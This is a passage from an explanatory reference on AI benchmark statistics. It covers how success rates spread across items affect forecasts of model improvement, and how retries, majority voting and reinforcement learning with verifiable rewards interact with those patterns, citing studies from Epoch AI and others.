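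The link also suggests that researchers can forecast pass@k at larger k by estimating the distribution of p and calculating pass@k from it, instead of extending a line fitted to pass@k at small k. Schaeffer and colleagues report that this method predicts the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error, or equally well with between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computation. Kazdan and colleagues later built on this idea by fitting a beta distribution to the counts.

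Such a forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of success rates near zero, where a few attempts per item give the least information. Nguyen's second set of results shows how it can fail. The coding agent attempted each of 231 tasks four times. It never solved 149 of them, and it solved 16 once, 21 twice, 18 three times and 27 every time. A beta distribution with the same average and intraclass correlation (0.63) fits these counts fairly well and predicts that 117 tasks would remain unsolved after 20 attempts.

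Nguyen also ran four variants of the agent, each with a small change in how the software presented its prompts, and detected no difference in their success rates. The five versions together made 20 attempts at each task and left 135 tasks unsolved. Any real differences between the versions would tend to increase the number of tasks solved at least once, so they cannot explain the shortfall. This agent probably has fewer tasks with a low but appreciable p than the beta distribution implies, and more with a p that is zero or extremely small.

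The same error affects the terminal figures in the table above, which come from fitting beta distributions to pass@32. That method would give an intraclass correlation above 0.7 instead of 0.63 if applied to Nguyen's 20 attempts, so the terminal figures may be somewhat too high.

The unsolved share of a finite test cannot follow a power law forever. If some items have a p of exactly zero, the share levels off above zero. If none do, the item with the smallest p eventually accounts for most of the share, which then falls exponentially. Distinguishing these cases takes many attempts. On a single task, twenty failures rule out only a p above about 14 per cent, and ruling out a p above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 failures. For the 135 unsolved tasks, that is 405,000 attempts, which would take Nguyen's workstation 67 days of continuous running at 250 attempts an hour.

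## Which pattern predicts rapid improvement

A model that solves every item on 5 per cent of its attempts can look as if it is about to master the whole test. The argument for expecting its score to rise fast has three premises:

1. An item's success probability, if it is above zero, measures how far the model is from solving that item reliably.
2. Progress raises a model's ability on all items together.
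3. Ability rises at a steady pace.

If all three are true, Model B's 100 items are equally far from reliable success. The same gain in ability would then make the model reliable on all of them, and a forecaster can work out when that gain will arrive. The score would go from 5 per cent to nearly 100 in a single rise. Model A's 95 unsolved items could be at any distance from reliable success, so a forecaster can't use this argument to predict when the model will solve them.

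This reasoning holds up well for one model taking two tests, but when two models take the same test, as Models A and B do, the same mathematics can favour Model A.

### One model on two tests

Suppose that on each attempt a model performs at its ability plus a random amount, and solves the item if the total exceeds the item's difficulty. The random amount follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, and its standard deviation is the *noise*. Then

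p = Φ((ability − difficulty) / noise),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Since Φ(−1.64) is 5 per cent and Φ(0) is 50 per cent, an item with a p of 5 per cent lies above the model's ability by 1.64 times the noise. The curve has almost the same shape as the Rasch curve but uses a different unit, so that 1.64 here corresponds to 2.94 there.

Now let the items' difficulties follow a normal distribution too, with a standard deviation called the *difficulty spread*. An attempt at a random item then involves two independent random amounts, one from the noise and one from the choice of item. Their variances add, which gives

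score = Φ(gap / √(noise² + spread²)),

where the gap is the model's ability minus the average difficulty. (The comparisons that follow from this formula are this reference's own calculations, not published results.)

Take a model with a noise of 1 and three tests on which it scores 5 per cent.

| | Spread 0 | Spread 1 | Spread 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation at a score of 5% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
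| Score one unit of ability earlier | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Score now | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Score after a gain of 1 | 26% | 17% | 9% |
| Score after a gain of 2 | 64% | 41% | 16% |
| Score after a gain of 3 | 91% | 68% | 24% |
| Gain needed to score 50% | 1.64 | 2.33 | 5.20 |

With a spread of 0, the test shows Model B's pattern, and the score reaches 50 per cent after ability rises by 1.64 units. With a spread of 3, the model has to solve progressively harder items, and reaching 50 per cent takes a rise of 5.2 units. The test with a spread of 0 also gives less warning of improvement, since the model would have scored only 0.4 per cent on it when its ability was one unit lower.

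Real results lie between these columns. The formula reproduces the average and the overlap of GPT-5 Pro's two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4 if the spread is about 2.6 times the noise. With that spread, going from 12.5 to 50 per cent takes a gain in ability of 3.2 times the noise, compared with 1.15 times if all the problems were equally hard for the model. Most of the repeated runs on auditing, banking and coding tasks had intraclass correlations between 0.4 and 0.75, which correspond to spreads of roughly 1.2 to 3.5 times the noise. On tests like those, going from 5 to 50 per cent takes a gain in ability 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as on a test where all the problems are equally hard for the model.

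### Two models on one test

On a fixed test with a spread of 1, two models can both score 5 per cent even if one is consistent from attempt to attempt and the other is erratic.

| | Consistent model (noise 0.1) | Erratic model (noise 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Score now | 5% | 5% |
| Score after a gain of 1 | 26% | 9% |
| Score after a gain of 2 | 63% | 16% |
| Gain needed to score 50% | 1.65 | 5.20 |

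The order is now reversed, and the model nearer to the per-attempt pattern needs to gain more than three times as much ability as the consistent model. Its ability is much lower, at 5.2 units below the difficulty of the average item, and nearly all of its successes come from luck. The consistent model gets the same score with hardly any luck, so its ability must be higher.

Making the erratic model more consistent would not help by itself. On an item with a p of 5 per cent, halving the noise while ability stays the same cuts p to 0.05 per cent, because a lucky attempt good enough to solve the item becomes much rarer. On an item with a p of 95 per cent, the same change raises p to 99.95 per cent. In general, less noise lowers success on every item below 50 per cent and raises it on every item above. (Noise here means luck in both directions. The slips in a chain of steps only do harm, so a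 model that makes fewer of them has gained ability in the sense of this formula.)

The two comparisons give opposite answers because the pattern depends on the ratio of spread to noise, while the speed of improvement depends on how large they are. A noise of 1 with a spread of 1 gives the same pattern at a 5 per cent success rate as a noise of 3 with a spread of 3, but reaching 50 per cent takes a gain of 2.33 units in the first case and 6.98 in the second. Repeated runs of one model on one test reveal only the ratio, so a forecaster also needs an ability scale that covers other models or other tests to find the size.

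Two models that took the same test may still differ in how much they must improve to reach a high success rate. An item that is easy for one model can be hard for another of equal overall ability, so the same 100 items might be close together in difficulty for Model B and spread out for Model A, with equal noise in both. In that case, Model B needs less improvement.

### The slopes of real benchmarks

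*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places many models and benchmarks on one scale. The researchers used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items, giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope (the counterpart of an item's discrimination). Both the paper and Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* interpret the slope as a measure of how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks varies. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rescales the capability numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

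Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. With these slopes, a rise from 5 to 50 per cent takes about 14 index points on ARC-AGI and about 37 on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year on their own scale, which converts to about 13 index points using the two models that anchor the index. At that pace, the rise takes about a year on ARC-AGI and nearly three years on WeirdML.

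Two mathematics tests show a similar contrast in the scores that Epoch AI published with the index. OTIS Mock AIME has practice problems for an American school competition, and FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 have harder problems.

| Test | Low score | Higher score | Difference in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | Claude 3 Opus, 5% (index 127) | o1-mini, 47% (index 137) | 10 points |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | GPT-4.1, 6% (index 136) | GPT-5, 27% (index 150) | 13 points |

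The scores feed into the index, so they are not an independent check on it. The lower rows also involve different models. One of them, o1-mini, is from the first generation of models that reasoned at length before answering, and that reasoning may have helped more with competition problems than with other work.

A slope is also weaker evidence of bunching than Epoch AI's description suggests. The score formula contains noise and spread only as the sum of their squares, so a shallow slope can come from widely scattered difficulties, noisy attempts, or both. WeirdML's shallower slope must mean its tasks are more widely scattered than ARC-AGI's if the noise is the same on both, but its tasks could be just as bunched if luck plays a larger part in WeirdML. Repeated attempts at each task would separate the two explanations. A forecaster who already knows the slope, though, would not predict the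 score any better by learning the pattern.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the website LessWrong, considers a designer who has 1,000 questions to write. If the questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep and the test can detect small differences between models, but only over a narrow range of ability. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range but measures each part of it less precisely. A rapid climb from 5 to 95 per cent may therefore reflect only the test's narrow range, and the models may have been improving no faster than before.

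Ability can also rise while the score stays flat. Hofmann and colleagues followed the model OLMo2-7B through the last 30 per cent of its training. Its accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated around the same level. Its estimated ability, based on 500 questions chosen to suit its level, kept rising to the end. The flat stretch here was near the top of the scale, but the curve of score against ability also flattens near the bottom.

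### A known distance and an unknown one

If the normal curve is right, an item with a p of 5 per cent lies 1.64 noise units above the model's ability. For an item with no successes, we can estimate only a minimum distance, however many times the model has failed. After 100 failures, p is probably below 3 per cent, which puts the item at least 1.9 noise units away. After 3,000 failures, p is probably below 0.1 per cent, and the distance is at least 3.1 units.

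This matters most for Model A. Suppose its 95 unsolved items are all 4 noise units above its ability. Their p is about 0.003 per cent, so nobody would see a success in any reasonable number of attempts. After a gain of 4 units, the model would solve each of them half the time, and its score would rise from 5 per cent to about 52. If the items were 40 units above its ability, the same gain would leave the score at 5 per cent. Today's results would look the same in both cases, so the per-item pattern predicts neither stagnation nor rapid progress.

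Large jumps from zero do occur, as Claude Opus 4.6 showed on METR's task of training a small chat model.

The score formula doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, the unsolved items start just beyond the model's ability and get harder without a gap, which is why the consistent model's score in the table rises so quickly. If a test has five easy items and 95 from a far harder subject, the real score curve has a long flat stretch in the middle, where the formula wrongly predicts a steady rise.

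Fitting item response theory to many models reduces the problem, since an item that a slightly stronger model solves is probably one that the weaker model's successors will soon solve. But it fails for items that no model in the data has solved. Hofmann and colleagues point out that these items all receive practically the same maximum difficulty, so the fit cannot distinguish items the next model will solve from items that will remain unsolved for years. They recommend refitting regularly as stronger models appear.

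Whole benchmarks have the same problem. On the newest and hardest ones, Ho and colleagues had few scores well above zero, so most of their data came from the flat part of the curve. They give these benchmarks much wider error margins and think the fit somewhat overestimates their difficulty, which would make forecasts for near-zero benchmarks too pessimistic. The current version of the index also enters a score of exactly zero as 0.1 per cent, because its statistical model cannot handle zeros. This is a sensible technical fix, but it is not evidence that the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance on those tasks.

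A low score above zero is more informative, though still imprecise. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50 per cent on the private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 would place a model on Epoch AI's index to within 0.75 points, while 95 per cent would place it only to within 4. The curve relating scores to the index is symmetrical, so the same method gives a margin of about 4 points at 5 per cent, or three to four months of progress at 13 points a year. The true margin may be narrower, because the essay assumes equal measurement noise at every score but warns that the real noise is smaller near 0 and 100 per cent.

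### Reading distance from a success rate

One objection to the claim that p measures distance is that a 5 per cent success rate can mean very different distances on different items. On the two-parameter curve, raising the success rate on an item from 5 to 50 per cent requires a gain in ability of 2.94 divided by the item's discrimination, which is 1.5 units at a discrimination of 2 and 5.9 at 0.5. At a discrimination of zero, no gain is enough. A 5 per cent rate that comes from guessing also gives no information about distance.

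A second model can supply the missing information. Suppose an older model solved an item on 1 per cent of its attempts and its successor solves it on 5 per cent. The odds of success have risen by a factor of 5.2. If the curve is logistic, another equal step in ability will multiply the odds by 5.2 again, raising the success rate to 22 per cent, and one more step will raise it to 59 per cent. If both models had been purely guessing, both would have scored 5 per cent, and the projection would stay there.

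This is a reasonable way to check a forecast, but telling a 1 per cent success rate from a 5 per cent one on a single item takes hundreds of attempts. Pooling many items reduces the attempts needed per item, but requires assuming that the items have similar curves. The extrapolation also depends on how the models improve. If one weak step keeps the success rate at 5 per cent, a successor that gets better at everything else will hardly change p.

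The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent fitted the scores about as well as their S-shaped curve. The two shapes differ most at low scores. Going from 1 to 5 per cent takes more than half as much additional ability as going from 5 to 50 on the S-shaped curve, but less than a tenth as much on the straight line. The available benchmark scores are therefore much stronger evidence that a nonzero score indicates distance than they are for any exact distance at a very low score.

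### Progress on some items and not others

If ability were a single quantity, training a model on any part of a test would improve its performance on the rest. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on easy questions improves performance on hard ones, and vice versa.

The researchers took six datasets, including school science questions, mathematics problems and the reasoning tasks in BBH. For each dataset, they collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and used the Rasch curve to estimate the difficulty of every question. They sorted the questions by difficulty into ten equal-sized groups. Then they trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and measured how the training changed each model's accuracy on the other nine groups.

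The gains were largest on groups next to the one used for training and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training the largest model on the easiest questions helped with other easy questions, but the benefit dropped quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. On BBH, training the same model on the hardest questions made it worse at easy ones than it was before training. On the science questions, there was almost no gain at any difficulty level. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, while the Llama models mostly did not.

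These results are evidence against the idea that any progress improves performance on all items together. They weaken the forecast for a bunched test less than the forecast for a test with scattered difficulties. Kordi and colleagues found the most transfer between items of similar difficulty, which is what a bunched test contains, while training at one level of a scattered test may not improve performance at the others. If anything, the experiment widens the predicted difference between the two tests.

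There are two reasons for caution about that reply. First, Kordi and colleagues averaged difficulty over thousands of models, whereas Model B's items are equally hard for one particular model and may be hard for unrelated reasons. Luo and colleagues found that even models with nearly equal totals can have opposite strengths. Second, people cannot easily see whether items are bunched in difficulty. Kordi and colleagues' difficulty estimates had little or no relation to most human measures, such as school grade or question length, so questions that look equally hard to their author may differ widely in difficulty for a model.

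The experiment also differs greatly from how developers produce new models. Kordi and colleagues trained on a single narrow band of difficulty to isolate the effect they wanted to study, but they note that this does not cover mixed or gradually harder material. Earlier studies that they review found more transfer. Peter Hase and others reported in 2024 that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data, and others found that hard data helped with easier questions. Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to those studies' use of human judgements and only two or three levels of difficulty, which would put many questions of similar difficulty for models in both the easy and hard groups.

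Evidence from whole benchmarks gives more support to the view that progress is general. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, a single capability number accounts for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. They also compared recent benchmarks on which major developers had publicly reported results with recent benchmarks on which those developers had not. Capability estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference should have been much larger if developers had been improving only what they advertised.

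Some scores still differ clearly from what a model's overall capability predicts. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Even within mathematics, models with the same index value can differ widely. Of three models that Epoch AI lists at 138.6, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning scored 40 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, o3-mini 64 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73 per cent. A forecast based on average ability could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points for a particular model.

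The average score can rise quickly without equal gains on every item. If ability rises by 1.64 noise units on all of Model B's items, the success rate on each goes from 5 to 50 per cent. If ability rises by 3.29 units on half of the items and not at all on the others, the success rate goes to 95 per cent on the first half and stays at 5 per cent on the rest, so the average is again 50 per cent. Such uneven progress makes Model B's pattern more like Model A's. The argument requires only a sufficient average gain, but Kordi and colleagues' results on BBH show that narrow training can fail to produce even that.

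### The pace of progress

Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.55 units a year for the best models has a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The estimate does not depend much on the choice of benchmarks. When they repeated the fit 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random, the typical result was 0.54.

A steady pace on this scale may still be partly a product of the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The statistical model's assumptions determine the size of each step. A different scale that keeps every AI model in the same order could turn a straight trend into one that speeds up or slows down.

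However, the best models' capabilities rose roughly in a straight line over time even though Ho and colleagues gave the fit no release dates or information about computing power, so the trend is not built into the method. Across the models that METR had tested, capability also accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the 50 per cent time horizon, which is measured in real units. A gain of 0.55 units in capability corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long, or a doubling roughly every four months. The agreement with time horizons makes a steady pace harder to dismiss as an accident of the formula, though it does not make either scale the correct one.

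The pace has probably changed at least once. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend's slope to change, the best fit placed the change in April 2024, several months before the rise of reasoning models. The slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for acceleration. In simulations without any acceleration, their method still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, which Ho and colleagues think is likely due to the rapid spread of reasoning models.

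Ho and colleagues extend the trend three years, to October 2028, and get a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast for a given date is therefore very uncertain even if the pace stays steady. They also warn that slower growth in computing power or AI's own contributions to research could change the trend.

A change in the pace of progress affects when scores rise, but not which of two tests rises first. A model that scores 5 per cent on both a bunched test and a scattered one needs to gain 1.64 units to reach 50 per cent on the bunched test and 5.2 units on the scattered one. It has to pass 1.64 on the way to 5.2, so it reaches 50 per cent on the bunched test first. At a constant pace, the scattered test takes 3.2 times as long. If the pace doubles as soon as the bunched test reaches 50 per cent, the scattered test takes 2.1 times as long. If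 progress stops after 2 units, the bunched test ends at 64 per cent and the scattered one at 16.

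## What retries, voting and training can do with each pattern

A user whose model scores 5 per cent can try to raise the score by retrying, taking a vote among many answers, or training the model on its correct answers. All three methods build on successes the model already has, so the results depend on how those successes are spread over the items.

### Retries with a reliable checker

Suppose a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, as a good set of software tests can. The user attempts every item once, sets aside the solved ones, and retries the rest.

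For Model A, each round after the first uses 95 attempts and solves no new items. Model C never gets past ten solved items. Model B, which needs 20 attempts per success on average, keeps solving more. Its chance of failing an item 59 times in a row is just under 5 per cent, so after 59 rounds it has solved about 95 of the 100 items. This takes about 1,900 attempts instead of 5,900, because solved items are not retried.

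*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that when attempts are independent, moving to another item after every failure is the best policy at any budget. A failure is evidence that the item is hard, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on an item with fewer failures. The order makes no difference for Model B, because its items are all equally hard. With Model A, a user who stays on each item until the model solves it has a 95 per cent chance of getting stuck forever on the first one.

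The order of attempts also matters for a model with a long tail of small success probabilities. In the earlier example, ten times as many attempts halved the number of unsolved items. If the supply of items is unlimited, making ten times as many attempts gets about twice as many solutions for a user who stays on each item until it is solved, and ten times as many for one who moves on after each failure.

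### The cost of a success

*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models on hacking challenges, proposes measuring this use of a model by *expected cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one challenge, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7 per cent of attempts at $3.81 per attempt, or $224 per success. On a longer challenge, it succeeded in 4.16 per cent at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. Many attackers can afford $224, even though a success rate of 1.7 per cent looks like near-inability.

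Cost per success has to be calculated separately for each item. At $1 an attempt, one run of Model A, B or C costs about $20 per success. But with Model A, a success costs $1 on five items, and no amount of spending will produce one on the other 95. With Model B, a success costs $20 on every item, and with Model C, it costs $2 on ten items.

Irregular limits the argument to attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders, the chance of success within the first few attempts matters more than the cost. For a challenge that no attempt has solved, the company asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, since giving up after $2 means much less than giving up after $10,000.

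The estimated cost per success is also imprecise when successes are rare. One success in 100 attempts at $1 each gives an estimate of $100, but the 95 per cent interval for the success rate p runs from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent, so the true cost could be from $18 to nearly $4,000.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Many tasks have no perfect checker. Take one that accepts every right answer and also 5 per cent of wrong ones.

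| Item success probability | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.001 | 2% |
| 0 | 0% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but more of the answers it accepts are wrong on items with a small p, because more of the attempts it checks are wrong. If the user keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer on all 100 items, about 51 of Model B's final answers are right, compared with 9 or 10 of Model C's and 5 of Model A's. For 95 per cent of Model B's accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept no more than about 3 of every thousand wrong answers.

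Qwen3.5-9B solved the MLflow task once in 32 attempts. When Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen judge its own attempts, it rated 31 of the 32 as successes, so its choice among them was practically random. The larger GLM-5.2 picked the one that worked. Over all the TBLite tasks, GLM's choices among Qwen's attempts passed 65 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Qwen's own choices.

Meir and colleagues prove that moving on after each failure remains the best policy with an imperfect checker, as long as the checker's rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers add up to less than 1. This policy finds the most correct answers per attempt, but many of the answers the checker accepts may still be wrong.

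### Voting

Without a checker, the user can collect many answers and take the most common one. This method, called *self-consistency* or majority voting, works for questions with short answers that a program can compare. With enough votes, it picks the right answer if that answer is more common than any single wrong answer, even if most attempts are wrong.

With voting, Model A still solves 5 items, because it gets those right on every attempt and the rest wrong on every attempt. On Model C's ten items, the right answer gets half the votes. It wins the vote on an item unless the wrong answers are all the same, in which case it ties. Winning on all ten raises the score to 10.

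Whether voting helps Model B depends on how its wrong answers are distributed. If they are spread evenly over 95 different answers, then in a thousand votes the right answer gets about 50 and each wrong one about 10, so Model B scores nearly 100 per cent. If one wrong answer turns up on 10 per cent of attempts, it gets about 100 votes, and Model B's score falls to practically zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, voting is bound to hurt Model B, because its errors fall on only three wrong options and at least one of them must be much more common than the right answer.

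Recent evidence suggests that a model's wrong answers to a question often match. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models less accurate on most of a set of hard science problems, because their answers concentrated on one wrong choice. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorts questions by how often a single attempt succeeds and finds that voting helps on the easy ones but is neutral or harmful on the hard ones. If the wrong answers had been scattered, voting could have helped on the hard questions too.

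Reasoning at length makes a model's wrong answers to a question more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers on five benchmarks. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. They also did so in all nine comparisons that used only problems both modes got wrong, so the effect is not only due to reasoning removing the easier errors. Across 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, no vote that gave more weight to confident answers reliably beat a plain vote.

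A user can also have the model reconsider a vote and replace the winning answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the wrong answers this corrects separately from the right answers it replaces with wrong ones. It also finds that methods that choose among the collected answers often fail because none of those answers is right. Model A likewise has no right answer to choose from on any of its 95 unsolved items.

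### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

Retries and voting leave the model as it was, whereas training can change p itself. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program marks the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats these steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, often eight.
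2. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. The software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

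If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125. The success has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and each failure has an advantage of −0.125. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to that update.

A group of G attempts is mixed with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Item success probability | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
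|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | never | never |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 99% | practically 100% |

In one pass over the test with groups of eight, Model B is expected to provide a signal on about 34 items, Model C on 10 and Model A on none. Over many passes, Model B provides a signal on every item.

The strength of the signal also depends on p. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that for the version of GRPO described here, it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to about a fifth of that maximum at p = 0.05. Averaged over a test, p(1 − p) is the within-item variance, so among models with the same average score, a lower intraclass correlation means more signal for this kind of training.

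Success also makes further training signal more likely. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with groups of 16, all attempts fail 18.5 per cent of the time when p is 0.1 but only 2.8 per cent of the time when p is 0.2. Signal can also become scarcer during training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes training in which 85 per cent of groups had no signal at the worst point, so the model practically stopped changing.

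A signal does not guarantee useful learning, though. A model that guesses among 20 options also produces mixed groups on 34 per cent of its items, and training would reward whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses.

### Whether training opens new items

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training only raises the success rate on items the starting model sometimes solves, or also lets the model solve items the starting model could never solve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still open.

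Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 per cent at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the starting model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved.

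Lucky guesses do not explain the starting models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers on 25 school problems that a starting model solved less than 5 per cent of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Their further claim, that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models, has weaker support. It rests partly on comparing the probabilities the starting model assigned to various solutions on only two problems.

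Small tests add little evidence about whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that it does not, based on a training run on Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, but the test had 30 problems, so that fall amounts to one problem.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) retested four of the models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems with 128 attempts at each. The starting model overtook the trained one in all four cases. Only one of these reversals was larger than chance would readily explain, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The limit on answer length also affected the outcome. One starting model never overtook its trained version when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens, but clearly did when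 the limit was 32,000. Under the shorter limit, it ran out of room on 31 per cent of its attempts, compared with 12 per cent for the trained version, and unfinished attempts count as failures.

Yang then gave four trained models and their starting models 128 attempts, with the longer limit, at each of 1,060 new competition problems. The published losses and differences in pass@128 imply these counts.

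| Trained model | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-7B | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 21 | 22 |

Training therefore adds some items to the set a model can solve and removes others, and the balance differs between models. ProRL argued in 2025 that long training on varied tasks expands what a model can solve. In Yang's test, the ProRL model's pass@1 rose by 11 percentage points, but the model lost three times as many problems as it gained.

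Some of these changes are luck. A problem with a p of 1 in 128 has a 37 per cent chance of yielding no success in 128 attempts, so it could appear in either column without any real change. But luck cannot explain every loss. The starting model solved two AIME 2024 problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

That divergence makes it less likely that training would raise Model B's success rate on all items together. Items with equal success probabilities give equally strong training signals on average, but the results can still differ. Yang finds that on the lost problems, the trained models finish their reasoning normally and keep arriving at the same wrong answer. In about half the cases, that answer was already the starting model's most common error. Voting would therefore fail on those problems too. Training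 could make Model B reliable on some items and consistently wrong on others, which would move it towards Model A's pattern.

Yang compared training methods by training copies of one small mathematics model and testing them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest ones. The four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096. One of them had gained 23 percentage points on a single attempt but finished 0.6 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. Another copy, trained to imitate written solutions, gained 12 points on a single attempt and finished 24 problems ahead of the starting model.

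Losses built up over a longer training run. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) follows a model on 150 problems, with 320 attempts at each. After 50 training steps, the model solved 91 of them. After 275 steps, it solved only 58 of those 91 and no others. It failed to solve the 33 lost problems in up to 2,048 further attempts each, but it solved all of 33 comparable problems that were still within its reach in 64 attempts or fewer each. The first 50 steps had made the model's right answers more varied, so stopping earlier would have avoided much of the narrowing.

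### Items on which every attempt fails

The strongest evidence that training can teach a model to solve items it previously always failed comes from experiments that gave the model some help. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes invented families of programming problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. The training included easier stages and a warm-up with partial credit. After a long period with almost no reward, the trained models suddenly reached near-perfect accuracy.

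Partial credit gives attempts different scores even when none succeeds completely. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), on training models to write code for graphics chips, starts from a success rate of about 6 per cent, at which more than 60 per cent of groups of eight attempts provide no training signal. It estimates that rewarding code that at least compiles raises the usable signal to about 44 per cent. But a model can learn to write code that compiles without getting any closer to a correct program.

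Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle about finding paths through a network, which their starting model never solved. Methods that rewarded intermediate progress or encouraged more varied attempts all failed. When they added easier versions of the puzzle to the training set, without changing the training method, the model eventually solved the original.

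Hints are another way to make a hard item easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the opening part of a known solution and adjusts its length so that some attempts succeed and others fail. This let the model learn from many problems that had given no training signal. The method should work best when the difficulty is spread across the solution. If one step is impossible for the model and all the others are easy, attempts will nearly always fail when the hint stops before that step and nearly always succeed when the hint includes it, so few groups of attempts will contain both successes and failures.

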